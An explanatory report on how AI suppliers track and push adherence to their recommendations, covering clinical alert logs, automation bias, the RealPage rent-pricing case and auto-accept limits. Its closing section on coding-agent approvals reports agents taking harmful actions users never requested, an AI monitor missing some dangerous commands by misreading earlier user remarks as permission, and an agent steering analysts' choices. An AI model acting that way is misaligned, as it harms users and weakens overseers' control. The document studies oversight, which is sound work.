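# AI suppliers that track whether users follow their recommendations: how to judge who decides

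## How suppliers track whether their advice is followed

Companies sell algorithmic advice on what rent to ask for a flat, which drug to order, how long a patient should stay in a nursing home and which applicant to interview. Some also record how often people follow that advice, and use dashboards, targets, default settings and account staff to encourage people to follow it more. The share of recommendations followed is the adherence rate, which some suppliers call the acceptance rate. A person is still formally in charge of each decision, but it is harder to say whether that person is really deciding and who should answer for a bad result.

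Every such arrangement has four parties. The supplier makes or runs the tool. The deploying organisation, such as a landlord, hospital, insurer or employer, uses it. The user is the person who receives a recommendation and may accept, change or reject it. The affected person is the tenant, patient, applicant or customer subject to the decision.

Suppose a hospital doctor is about to sign a prescription. The hospital's record system sends a request to a supplier's software under HL7's *CDS Hooks*, a standard for connecting patient records to outside advice tools. The request typically includes identifiers for the doctor and the patient. Ideally within about half a second, the software returns a card to the doctor's screen. The card has a one-sentence summary of under 140 characters, a mark of urgency, and a button that would switch the patient to another drug. The doctor disagrees, dismisses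 the card, picks "Contraindicated" from a short list of reasons and types a line of explanation.

The supplier then receives a short message with the card's identifier, the outcome ("accepted" or "overridden"), the reason, the comment and the time of the action. The message does not name the doctor, but the supplier can use the card's identifier to match it to the original request, which does. The supplier can also estimate roughly how long the doctor took by subtracting the time the card was sent from the time of the action. If the doctor had ignored the card, the supplier would have received no message, because the standard has no report for ignored cards.

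The hospital's own logs can be more detailed. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* examined 616 alerts that primary care doctors had opened. Doctors went straight to the patient's record after about a third of them, and the rest stayed on screen for a median of 15 seconds. Reports then combine such entries, and none of this information goes to the patient. The manual for one hospital system, CPSI's *Decision Support Intervention* (2024), describes a dashboard of advice triggered, acknowledged and commented on, which staff can filter by organisation, period or type of advice.

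The morning's events included a recommendation, a response, a record of the response and a report, which together make up most of a feedback loop. The loop is complete when someone uses the report to pressure the user about the next recommendation.

### Why suppliers keep the record

Suppliers track whether users follow their advice partly to find faults in the tool. For example, *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large academic health system where pop-ups demanding a response fired 53,106 times a month for inpatients and took up about 71 hours of staff time. It also cites earlier research in which clinicians ignored as many as 96% of alerts. An alert that nearly everyone dismisses is probably wrong, badly timed or already known to the reader, and the reasons users give for dismissing it help the supplier work out which.

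A second purpose of tracking is to prove the product's value to the customer. A supplier that can show a hospital or a landlord that staff act on its advice has an argument for renewing the contract. Both purposes use the same data. In HL7's CDS Hooks, the function now called "feedback" was called the "analytics endpoint" in an earlier version.

Sometimes the law requires a record of what users do with advice. ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024), a guide from the US office that oversees the certification of health-record software, lists what certified products had to let users report about certain kinds of advice: the advice itself, the action taken, any comment, the user, the date and the location. A later deregulatory rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), may change this requirement. It covers decision support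 among much else and takes effect 60 days after its publication, scheduled for 28 October 2026. Pennic reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) that the rule removes 14 certification criteria and ends the requirement for "model cards", the descriptions of AI tools that accompanied decision support.

Finally, a supplier may earn more when customers follow its advice, because its fees, renewals or reputation depend on the results the advice is supposed to produce. It then has a reason to want customers to follow the advice even when refusing would be sensible. The US Justice Department alleged in a 2024 lawsuit that RealPage, which sells rent-pricing software, encouraged landlords to follow its recommendations through an "auto accept" function and advisors who monitored compliance.

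The same log can serve these different purposes. If an engineer at the supplier reads the doctor's comment and discovers that the tool missed an allergy, the log has served oversight, and the supplier changes the tool. If the override instead lowers a percentage on a manager's screen, and the manager asks the doctor to explain the figure, the doctor changes how they respond to the tool. The log entry is identical in both cases, so an assessor learns much more from finding out who acts on an override, and how, than from knowing that a log exists.

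Monitoring does not by itself make people careless. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put pilots of computerised aircraft through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. The accountability that the experimenters imposed had no significant effect. But in a later analysis, pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Still, the result suggests asking users whether they expect to answer for the outcome or for disagreeing with the tool.

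### A scale of influence

Suppliers and deploying organisations can put very different amounts of pressure on users to follow the same recommendation. The scale below runs from the least pressure to the most. One arrangement often combines several steps, and suppliers and organisations can move up the scale without improving the advice.

1. Recording only. The log exists, but nobody uses it to show users or their managers how often they agree.

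2. Reporting to the user. People see their own figure. At a Chinese medical-device company that Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied, the internal AI assistant showed each employee a running count of queries for the month.

3. Reporting to a manager. Someone with power over the user's pay, workload or prospects sees the figure. The supplier's account staff can play a similar part if they see it and ring up to discuss it.

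4. Setting targets. The medical-device company demanded 200 queries a month from about 5,000 employees. Those who missed the target got a warning the first time, and repeated failure brought a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

5. Making refusal harder. This is friction: the extra time, steps, explanation or exposure that one choice costs compared with another. CDS Hooks recommends that record systems show the doctor a list of reasons when a card supplies one and the doctor dismisses it, and it allows them to pre-select the supplier's preferred option. Repetition is friction too. In the cancer clinics that *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* covers, an alert about screening for tobacco use fired 2.7 times on average before staff completed it. Postponing that alert took 52 seconds and completing it took 53, so putting it off saved almost nothing.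 For a second alert, about support for quitting, postponing took longer: 67 seconds against 50.

6. Accepting by default. With auto-acceptance, software carries out recommendations within set limits and nobody reviews each one. CDS Hooks provides for this as well, under the name "system actions": changes that the supplier's software proposes and the hospital's record system may apply without user intervention.

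Friction can be useful. Asking a doctor why they refused a recommendation takes a few seconds and may give the supplier its best evidence that the tool is wrong. Problems arise when refusing takes more effort than the reason is worth to anyone, or when the doctor can accept a doubtful recommendation without giving a reason.

### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Two lines of experiments explain why people disagree so sharply about whether this kind of pressure is harmful.

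Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on work with Kathleen Mosier and others, Skitka distinguished two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's directive without checking it, or despite contrary signs from other sources.

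Skitka tested how 80 students used an automated aid in a simple flight simulator. Across 100 events, the students had to respond to gauges and to points on a map while keeping a symbol on a moving target. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. On six events the aid stayed silent, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 among students without it. On six others the aid gave a wrong directive, and students followed an average of 3.92. Only one student followed none. The students estimated the aid's reliability at about 82% when it was actually 94%, so blind faith does not explain these errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the findings as a warning about cockpit design.

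Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it. The averages imply that the aid led to about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the other twelve. If people behaved the same way with a worse aid, which the experiment did not test, the advantage would disappear at roughly one failure in five. These were students doing a toy task, so the exact figure should not be generalized, but the broader pattern should hold elsewhere. Following a good tool can improve the average decision while making people worse at catching the tool's mistakes.

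Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion*. In their first study, 361 participants played admissions officers and forecast how well business students had done. Some first saw a statistical model make 15 forecasts, some made 15 themselves, some did both and some did neither. Each then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, and therefore its errors, were less likely to choose it.

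Preferring human forecasts meant accepting larger errors, because the model beat people in all five studies. People's forecasts had 15 to 29% more error than the model's for students, and 90 to 97% more when ranking American states by airline passengers. Even participants who had watched the model outperform a person chose it less often than those who had never seen it perform, although in one of the four comparisons the difference was small enough to be chance. Algorithms have also outperformed people on other tasks. Dietvorst and colleagues cite an analysis of 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour in which algorithms beat human forecasters by 10% on average.

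A supplier that pushes users to follow its advice may be correcting a serious mistake, but it may also have gentler ways to do so. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. On that evidence, giving users some control can make them more likely to use good advice, so a supplier has less excuse for making its advice impossible to refuse.

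A hospital committee worried about automation bias wants doctors to override recommendations more often, while one worried about algorithm aversion wants them to override less. Both can be right about the same doctor, who may accept a wrong recommendation and later reject a good one. Pressure that raises adherence overall makes doctors less likely to reject good recommendations but more likely to accept wrong ones.

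### When the adherence rate becomes a target

When users have no target to meet, their adherence rate carries some information about the tool, because it tends to fall when the advice gets worse, provided users can tell. A target weakens that connection. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart’s Law* gives the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Once a user's standing depends on the rate, the rate can rise because the advice improved or because disagreeing became unpleasant, and the supplier can't tell which from the rate alone. Users under pressure also stop recording the refusals that would have shown the supplier the tool's faults.

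The best recent evidence is about targets for using AI, rather than tracking whether users follow its advice. Before the medical-device company set its target, only 14.8% of employees had ever tried the assistant. The target brought a wave of first-time users, but Gong and colleagues found that 12% of those who used the tool submitted exactly 200 queries in the month, and that 31% of queries were repeats or unrelated to work. The company later cut the target to 100, and its branches made the change at different times, which allowed a comparison between them. Queries fell by 30%, with repeated or off-task ones making up about 90% of the drop, and monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%. Amazon had a similar problem. Human Resources Director's *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (2026) reports that the company shut down an internal leaderboard of AI use over "tokenmaxxing",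 the practice of running up usage for the sake of the score.

Adherence targets are probably easier to game than usage targets, and the gaming is harder to detect. A researcher can read an employee's queries and identify those written only to raise the count, but a doctor who clicks "accept" just to keep an adherence rate up leaves the same record as one who agreed.

An assessor therefore starts with how a recommendation becomes a decision, which RealPage's rent software illustrates, and with what auto-acceptance leaves for people to decide. The next step is to examine the consequences of refusing a recommendation, as in the nursing-home stays that naviHealth managed for insurers. The assessor can then ask what the adherence rate shows, whether users reject the right recommendations, and how the answers differ in clinical care and in hiring. The remaining steps are to test for meaningful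 human control, which requires that people can understand, influence and answer for a decision, and then to examine who is responsible for the outcome and which contract terms keep refusal possible.

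## Trace how a recommendation becomes a decision: apartment rents

The most detailed public account of what happened to RealPage's rent recommendations comes from the plaintiffs in an antitrust case against the company. The US government and a group of states filed the case in August 2024 and amended their complaint in January 2025 to add six property management companies. Paragraphs 61 to 72 of the amended complaint follow a recommendation from a property manager's screen to the rent offered. An assessor should try to write the same kind of account for any tool whose supplier tracks whether users follow its recommendations, since a contract may show only that the user is free to refuse.

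No trial has tested the complaint's allegations. RealPage settled with the federal government without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing, according to Rico (2025), *Deal emerges from antitrust lawsuit that alleged landlords used pricing software*. A judge approved that settlement in May 2026, according to WSOC-TV. Ten states that had joined the lawsuit stayed out of the deal and argue that they can still pursue their own case (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). Renters brought a separate class action in Tennessee, and the court there approved the settlements, according to Strupp (2026), *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing. The court has not decided who is right, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation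 (No. II)*.

### The property manager's morning

A recommendation starts with a floor plan, meaning all the flats in a building that share a layout. The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the settlement, describes two RealPage products, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar. Both used confidential records from landlords, such as rental applications, signed leases and renewal offers, to recommend prices to competing landlords. In AI Revenue Management, one model estimated how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for a flat, and others estimated how likely a current tenant was to renew.

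Rules called "guardrails" could then override the models. The government alleged that the software would not recommend a rent below a floor that depended on the building's competitors, although it could recommend one above the corresponding ceiling. A manager who thought the right rent was below the floor would therefore have to reject the software's recommendation to charge it.

According to the government, the property manager had three options each day: accept the recommended rent, keep yesterday's rent, or override the recommendation with a different figure. Keeping yesterday's rent is also a way to refuse the recommendation. But if yesterday's rent was a recommendation the manager had accepted, the software still influenced the price.

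The manager could accept recommendations in bulk but had to refuse them one at a time. Suppose a building has twelve floor plans and each refusal takes two minutes to enter and explain. Accepting everything takes one action, while refusing everything takes 24 minutes, not counting the wait for a reply. The difference is trivial on an ordinary day, when the manager disagrees about one floor plan. But refusing takes longest when it is most useful, which is when the software is wrong about the whole building, perhaps because a large employer nearby has just closed and every rent needs to come down.

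The complaint alleges that managers had to supply "specific business commentary" each time they refused a recommendation. RealPage's *Frequently Asked Questions about Revenue Management Software* (2022) gives examples of good reasons to depart from a recommendation: road construction, flats that are not ready, building work at the property, or a new development across the street. The software does not have these facts. Asking for them is sensible because a manager who can name one probably has a good case, and RealPage can learn from it.

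But a manager may know all the same facts as the software and still think it has overestimated demand. That judgment is harder to express as a specific business reason, and a reviewer who has the software's forecast can easily treat it as a hunch. The US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Memorandum Opinion* (2023) recounts a similar allegation by the renters, which the court accepted as true only to decide whether their case could go ahead. The renters said RealPage's advisors challenged refusals and expected reasons "pertaining to property management operations". If reviewers applied that rule strictly, managers could correct the software when it was missing a fact but had no accepted way to object that its forecast was wrong.

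The reviewer was a pricing advisor employed by RealPage. The government alleged that these advisors reviewed refusals and could escalate disagreements to the property manager's superior. A RealPage employee therefore judged whether the landlord's employee had a good enough reason to reject RealPage's advice. The superior worked for the landlord, so the landlord could still make the final decision. But a manager who expected to defend a $40 difference in rent to both an advisor and a boss might reasonably decide that refusing wasn't worth the trouble.

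In the Tennessee case, renters alleged that more people could see when a client refused a recommendation. They said RealPage's advisors reviewed pricing daily and issued weekly reports, and that from late 2019 the company tracked each client's overall acceptance rate and which employee had asked to depart from a recommendation. They also said RealPage held quarterly meetings with some clients' executives and told them how much revenue they had supposedly lost by refusing.

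There is some reason to doubt that figure, because nobody can observe what a flat would have earned at a rent the landlord never charged. Suppose the manager asked $1,900 instead of a recommended $2,000 and a tenant took the flat at once. The apparent loss is $100 a month. But if the flat would have stood empty for a month at $2,000, the landlord would have given up $1,900 in rent to gain $100 a month, and would have needed 19 months at the higher rent to recover it. An executive who sees only the first calculation will think the manager made a mistake. The renters' allegations, as the court recounts them, include no matching estimate of what landlords gained when managers were right to refuse a recommendation.

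The two sets of allegations agree closely, but they are not independent. The renters sued first, and in November 2023 the government filed a statement supporting the legal adequacy of their complaints, so its lawyers knew their account before bringing their own case. The renters relied in part on a former pricing advisor, who would have known the process but perhaps not how it worked for every client. An assessor with access to the company could settle much of this by tracing a sample of refusals from the manager's first entry to the rent that appeared on the building's website.

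### What remained after a refusal

The software could still influence a rent after the landlord refused its recommended price. In paragraph 57 of the amended complaint, the government alleged that competitors' data shaped the prices of individual flats even in those cases.

This was possible because the software first recommended a rent for the floor plan and then calculated a price for each flat. Suppose it recommends $2,000 for a two-bedroom floor plan and the manager overrides it with $1,900. The software then uses $1,900 to calculate the price of each flat. If competitors' data affect that second calculation, the renter's price depends partly on those data, even though the record shows that the manager rejected the recommendation.

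RealPage says competitors' data play a more limited role. According to its FAQ, the software first uses a building's own leasing and availability to decide whether a rent should rise, fall or stay the same. It then uses aggregated, anonymised rent data from several sources to help decide how far the rent should move. RealPage also denies that the software considers how many flats are available at other properties. This account covers how the software arrives at a recommendation, but doesn't address the allegation about what happens after a landlord refuses one.

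An assessor can test this directly by taking a recommendation that a user refused, holding the user's own figure fixed, and rerunning the later steps with different competitor data. If the final price changes, the tool is still influencing the outcome. The same test would work for a hiring tool that keeps ranking applicants after a recruiter has rejected its shortlist. Asking users whether they felt free to refuse would miss this influence, because they may not know about it.

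### Commitments that came before the daily choice

Before a manager saw the day's recommended rents, the landlord had already made choices that affected how easily the manager could reject them. According to the complaint, these choices included using the software exclusively to quote rents, changing commission plans, and adopting revenue growth as the official measure of performance.

Exclusive use means that leasing staff quote the software's prices and don't keep a separate price list. RealPage has a serious argument for this, but it supports limits on private bargaining much better than it supports pressure to accept recommendations. In its FAQ, RealPage encouraged landlords to publish non-negotiable prices, partly because letting staff negotiate with each applicant could lead to discrimination in breach of fair housing law. A renter who is bad at haggling, or whom the leasing agent dislikes,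 may be better off with a published price. But fairness between applicants requires only that everyone be offered the same price for the same flat, and a manager who lowers the rent for all applicants treats them as consistently as one who accepts the recommendation.

Commission plans affect what staff want the rent to be. A leasing agent who earns a fixed sum for each signed lease benefits from a lower rent that fills the flat quickly, even if the landlord would earn more by waiting. Tying the agent's pay to revenue would correct that, but one of the few people in the building with a reason to argue for a lower rent would lose that reason. Whether this is good depends on how often the agent was arguing from knowledge of the building rather than from a wish to get paid.

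Making revenue growth the official measure has a similar effect on managers. RealPage itself says that some landlords accept lower rents to keep their buildings full, while others tolerate vacancies to get higher rents. A manager working for the first kind of landlord may refuse an increase because it would drive out reliable tenants. If head office judges the manager by quarterly revenue growth, the refusal can look like a failure before its benefits have had time to appear. The performance review is a poor check on the software because both use much the same measure.

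Landlords could also have their own staff oversee pricing, but the complaint alleges that RealPage certified those staff. The renters similarly alleged that landlords who did not use RealPage's advisors had to let the company train their internal revenue managers. Certification can be a good way to make sure people understand complicated software, but an assessor should ask what the course teaches them to do with a bad recommendation, and whether the supplier can withdraw the certificate from someone who rejects too many recommendations. An in-house reviewer who learned from the supplier which reasons justify rejecting a recommendation may make the same decisions as the supplier's own advisor.

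These commitments change what a manager gains or loses by refusing a recommendation, though none forces the manager to accept a particular rent. They take effect before any recommendation appears, so a log of daily decisions will not reveal them. An assessor has to look for them in the contract, the pay plan and the training material. The settlement now bars RealPage from requiring landlords to accept recommendations or giving them incentives to do so.

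### RealPage's case for the process

In a public statement before the government sued, RealPage (2024) denied controlling its customers' rents, insisting that landlords were completely free to turn down any price the software suggested and were "never punished for declining". In its FAQ, the company had already told landlords that they could follow, modify or ignore a recommendation, and warned that agreeing every time might be a sign of ineffective use. After the federal settlement, Rico quoted the company's lawyer, Stephen Weissman, who argued that its past use of nonpublic data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

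The company argued that review stops managers from pricing on emotion, which is plausible. A manager who has seen a flat sit empty for three weeks may panic and cut the rent too far, and another may refuse a decrease out of pride in the building. Dietvorst and colleagues found evidence of algorithm aversion, which gives some support to the general worry. A second opinion could save the landlord money, and sometimes save a renter from an inflated rent.

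Landlords may well have wanted their staff reviewed. The renters alleged that landlords paid RealPage separate fees for pricing advisors and training, and a company that pays for a reviewer presumably sees some value in the review. RealPage also gave an example of customers using their discretion. It reported that many landlords voluntarily capped their rents after Hurricane Harvey displaced many households in Houston in 2017 and demand for apartments jumped.

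RealPage's statement and the government's allegations can both be true because they concern different people. RealPage's statement is about its customer, the landlord, which is the deploying organisation. The allegations are about the user, the property manager. A landlord can be completely free under the law to reject a price while its manager has to write an explanation, satisfy an advisor and perhaps persuade a superior. The Houston example is also about landlords setting a policy for an emergency, so it is little evidence of whether one manager could easily refuse one recommendation in ordinary circumstances.

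A landlord doesn't have to let each manager set rents alone, so if it deliberately chose those limits, they may be a proper management decision. But it then can't cite the manager's freedom to refuse as proof that a person was independently checking the software. The landlord's own independence needs separate evidence, such as whether its executives ever changed the review process, rejected an advisor's objection or asked for a different target.

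The antitrust case makes that independence especially important. The renters alleged that RealPage had a reason beyond any single client's profits to discourage refusals, because if nine landlords in an area raise their rents and a tenth does not, the tenth may attract renters and leave the others with empty flats. On that theory, a refusal could be good for the landlord that made it but bad for RealPage's other customers, so an advisor employed by RealPage would be a poor judge of whether it was sensible.

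The claim about emotional pricing has a different problem. In the process the government described, a refusal led to review, but nobody asked for specific business commentary when a manager accepted. Managers can accept for bad reasons too, such as being busy, fearing their boss or hoping for a rent that no one will pay. A process meant to catch careless pricing would also check some acceptances, perhaps a random tenth, to see whether managers could explain why they agreed.

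A landlord could also measure whether the reviews help by letting a random sample of refusals stand, sending the rest to an advisor as usual, and comparing revenue and vacancies in the two groups over the following months. If the reviewed prices did better, that would support RealPage's argument from the landlord's point of view. Renters might judge the result differently, since the extra revenue could come from higher rents.

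### Questions for mapping other arrangements

The same approach works for a hospital, an insurer or an employer. The assessor should watch a user handle real recommendations, then compare what happened with the contract, the training material and the logs. Six questions cover most of the path from recommendation to decision.

1. What can the user choose? List every option on the screen, including postponing and leaving things as they are. Then look for outcomes the tool will not offer, such as a rent below its floor. A user who must refuse the tool to reach a reasonable outcome has less choice than the number of buttons suggests.

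2. How much effort does each option take? Time users as they accept one recommendation, refuse one and refuse a whole batch. Include the emails and calls that follow, because a refusal that takes ten seconds on screen may lead to half an hour of argument. Test a case where the tool is wrong about everything, since that is where a missing bulk option costs most.

3. Who sees a refusal? Find out their names, who employs them and whether they affect the user's pay or prospects. Then ask who sees an acceptance. If a refusal goes to the user's boss and an acceptance goes to no one, the user has a reason to accept that has nothing to do with the quality of the advice.

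4. Who can reverse it? Follow refusals through to the final outcome, and record who changed them and why. Suppose users refuse 100 recommendations and withdraw 40 after a call from the supplier. A log of final decisions will show 60 refusals, which hides both the original disagreement and the call. It is also worth checking whether anyone can reverse an acceptance just as easily.

5. What happens if nobody acts? Leave a recommendation unanswered in a test system and see what the affected person would receive. The old decision may stay in force, the case may wait, or the software may carry out the recommendation through auto-acceptance. The assessor should repeat the test while a refusal is under review. If the recommended rent applies until the advisor agrees to something else, a slow review produces the same result as a rejected refusal.

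6. What does the tool still influence after a refusal? Trace the user's figure through every later calculation until it reaches the affected person. Where the supplier won't allow a rerun with different data, the assessor should at least get a written list of the data that each later step uses, and should not count a refusal as an independent decision until that list is complete.

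## Check what auto-acceptance leaves for people to decide

With auto-acceptance, a property manager gives one standing instruction instead of making a daily choice about each floor plan. In a building with twelve floor plans, that instruction can replace 4,380 decisions a year.

A standing instruction can still be a real human decision. A landlord who tells staff to follow the software's recommendations, but to call if one would change a rent by more than 2%, may have thought harder than a manager who quickly clicks through twelve recommendations. The landlord has, however, decided on the limits rather than on any particular rent. An assessor has to find out who set the limits, whether they ever stop a recommendation, and who reviews the ones that pass.

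### How RealPage's limits allegedly worked

The government alleged that RealPage's auto-accept feature had default limits of 3% a day and 8% a week (amended complaint, paragraphs 66 to 68, reprinted in the Federal Register, 2025).

Because a cap of 8% a week compounds, a rent of $2,000 can rise to $2,721 in four weeks, an increase of about 36%, without anyone having to review it. The daily limit adds little protection, because rises of 3% a day reach the weekly cap on the third day. A rise that large would require the software to keep recommending steep increases, and a shortage of applicants would normally end the climb much sooner. But the limits are meant for occasions when the software is badly wrong, and these limits control only how fast the mistake grows.

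The government also alleged that when a recommendation exceeded a limit, the software accepted it up to the limit. Suppose the software recommends raising a $2,000 rent to $2,400. If exceeding the limit triggered a review, the manager would have to consider a 20% increase. Partial acceptance instead delays the full increase by about two weeks, provided the software keeps recommending $2,400 and nobody steps in. The rent goes to $2,160 in the first week, $2,333 in the second and $2,400 in the third.

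According to the complaint, RealPage advised its staff to have clients widen the limits over time, and to switch on auto-acceptance at 0% for reluctant clients. A 0% limit should let through only recommendations to leave a rent unchanged, so it changes almost nothing at first. But the client has then adopted auto-acceptance, and the next conversation is about raising the limit to 1% or 3%.

A careful landlord might start the same way, watching the software for a few months and widening the limits if its recommendations turned out well. The assessor should ask what prompted each increase. Widening the limit was a decision based on evidence if the landlord compared recommended rents with vacancies and signed leases, but not if an advisor suggested it because the landlord had used the feature for six months.

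The federal court's judgment now limits RealPage's use of auto-accept, but other suppliers offer similar features, such as the "autopilot" mode in Cendyn's hotel-pricing software.

### Who chose the limits, and do they stop anything?

The assessor should ask for the limits in force at every building, with the date of each change and the name of whoever made it. If 90 of 100 buildings still have the supplier's default, the supplier has in effect chosen the limits, even if the contract gives that choice to the landlord.

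People often leave defaults alone. Jachimowicz, Duncan, Weber and Johnson combined 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants in total, and found an average effect of 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations, according to a summary by Columbia Business School. If people were otherwise evenly split between two options, the larger figure would mean that about 63% choose an option when it is the default and about 37% choose it when the other option is the default.

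Results vary widely around that average, and some studies found no effect or the opposite one. Decision time seems to explain part of the variation. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) found across four experiments and four pilots that defaults had a larger advantage when people decided quickly, and little or none when they had longer. The best-known research on defaults concerns choices such as organ donation and pension plans, so the effect may differ in size for a landlord configuring software. But it is still worth asking whether the landlord chose the limits after studying the figures or agreed to preselected ones during a setup call.

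To test the limits, the assessor can run last year's recommendations through them and count how many they would have stopped. If the software rarely changes a rent by more than 2% in a day, a daily limit of 3% will rarely stop anything. The assessor should also add up the changes over a month or a quarter, because a series of small changes can pass every daily check.

A better limit would apply to the total change since a named person last reviewed the rent. With a cap of 10%, the $2,000 rent in the earlier example would stop at $2,200 in the second week until someone reviewed it. The landlord would still avoid thousands of routine approvals.

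Finally, someone at the deploying organisation should regularly examine a sample of the automatically accepted recommendations. The assessor should ask for that person's name and when a review last led to a change.

### Approvals in AI coding agents

For AI coding agents, researchers and at least one supplier have published more detailed data on what people do when they can hand over approvals. An agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code writes software and also runs commands and changes files on the developer's computer. In its manual mode, it asks for permission before most such actions.

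Developers approve nearly all the commands Claude Code asks to run. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reported an approval rate of 93%, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reported 97%. Most of these commands are harmless, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, which suggests that they push back when they have something substantial to consider.

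A test with dangerous commands shows more clearly how closely people read routine requests. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work in a test environment and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, and it blocked 937 (89%). The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so combining their refusals with auto mode's blocks would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

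The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than at work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in letting its agent run longer without interruption. Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepted that constant requests wear people down and that auto mode is the better option. But Willison also pointed out that it let through 11% of dangerous commands, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

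Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. At the severity level that includes deleting data from a live system, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and Anthropic's documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, suggests manual approval for sensitive work, where mistakes are likely to be more serious.

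People also delegate more to agents as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and start watching for trouble.

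That is plausible, but the two figures are averages across many users, so the people who stopped approving may not be the ones who interrupted. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found no sign that those who gave agents more autonomy compensated with other forms of oversight. They tended to approve more actions without close review and were no more likely to use safeguards. Only 20% of all respondents kept logs of their agents' actions or audited them. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review.

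Some users had written standing rules that were much broader than they looked. As of June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule allowing certain commands without a permission request. Many of these rules allowed anything run through Python, a programming language. Such a rule names only one tool, but a Python program can do nearly anything the user can, including deleting files. The weekly 8% cap on rents has the same weakness, since a landlord can agree to it without realising how much it permits in a month. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules so that its own check covers the commands they would have let through.

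Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. Anthropic had acknowledged in February that the earlier requirement to approve each action might partly explain how new users behaved. The supplier's choice of default therefore affects how much people delegate, and approval figures reflect the product as well as its users. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* similarly argues that developers can deliberately choose an agent's autonomy rather than treat it as a consequence of the agent's abilities.

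### When it makes sense to stop approving each decision

The case for delegation is strong where people already approve recommendations by reflex. A manager who would have accepted all twelve rents with one click gives up very little judgment when the software accepts them automatically. Reading everything may also be impossible. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even non-technical employees there would need half their working week to read all the output of their AI agents. Anthropic argues that requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and its experiment supports that.

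The argument depends on people spending the time they save on the exceptions, so the exceptions have to reach them. Claude Code goes back to asking the user if auto mode blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. By contrast, under the partial acceptance alleged against RealPage, a recommendation could hit the limit week after week while the rent kept moving towards the recommended figure.

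The limits also have to separate routine decisions from consequential ones, and size alone is a poor guide. A 3% rent increase for a tenant deciding whether to renew may matter more than an 8% increase on an empty flat. Claude Code never automatically approves certain deletions in any mode, however often the user has approved other commands. But it is hard to write an instruction that covers exactly what its author meant. In Anthropic's test, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as permission.

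Past approvals are a poor reason to widen the limits. In the survey *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 33.6% of the 107 software practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. The researchers warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue. A supplier that cites a manager's 200 consecutive acceptances to justify a wider limit should have to show that the accepted rents were good.

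Someone also needs to be able to notice a mistake and undo it in time. Anthropic notes that software is unusually favourable here because developers can test code before releasing it. It estimates that only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled from its customers' systems appeared irreversible. Mistakes in rent-setting are much harder to notice and undo. A tenant who signs a lease at an inflated price may pay it for a year, and an overpriced flat that finds a tenant looks like a success to the landlord. Evidence that delegation works for code should therefore count for little in rent-setting unless the landlord has another way to find mistakes.

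Sending an exception to a person does not guarantee independent judgment. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked with an agent that favoured a randomly assigned option, and they chose that option 86% of the time. Because the assignment was random, the analysts' existing views can't explain a figure that high.

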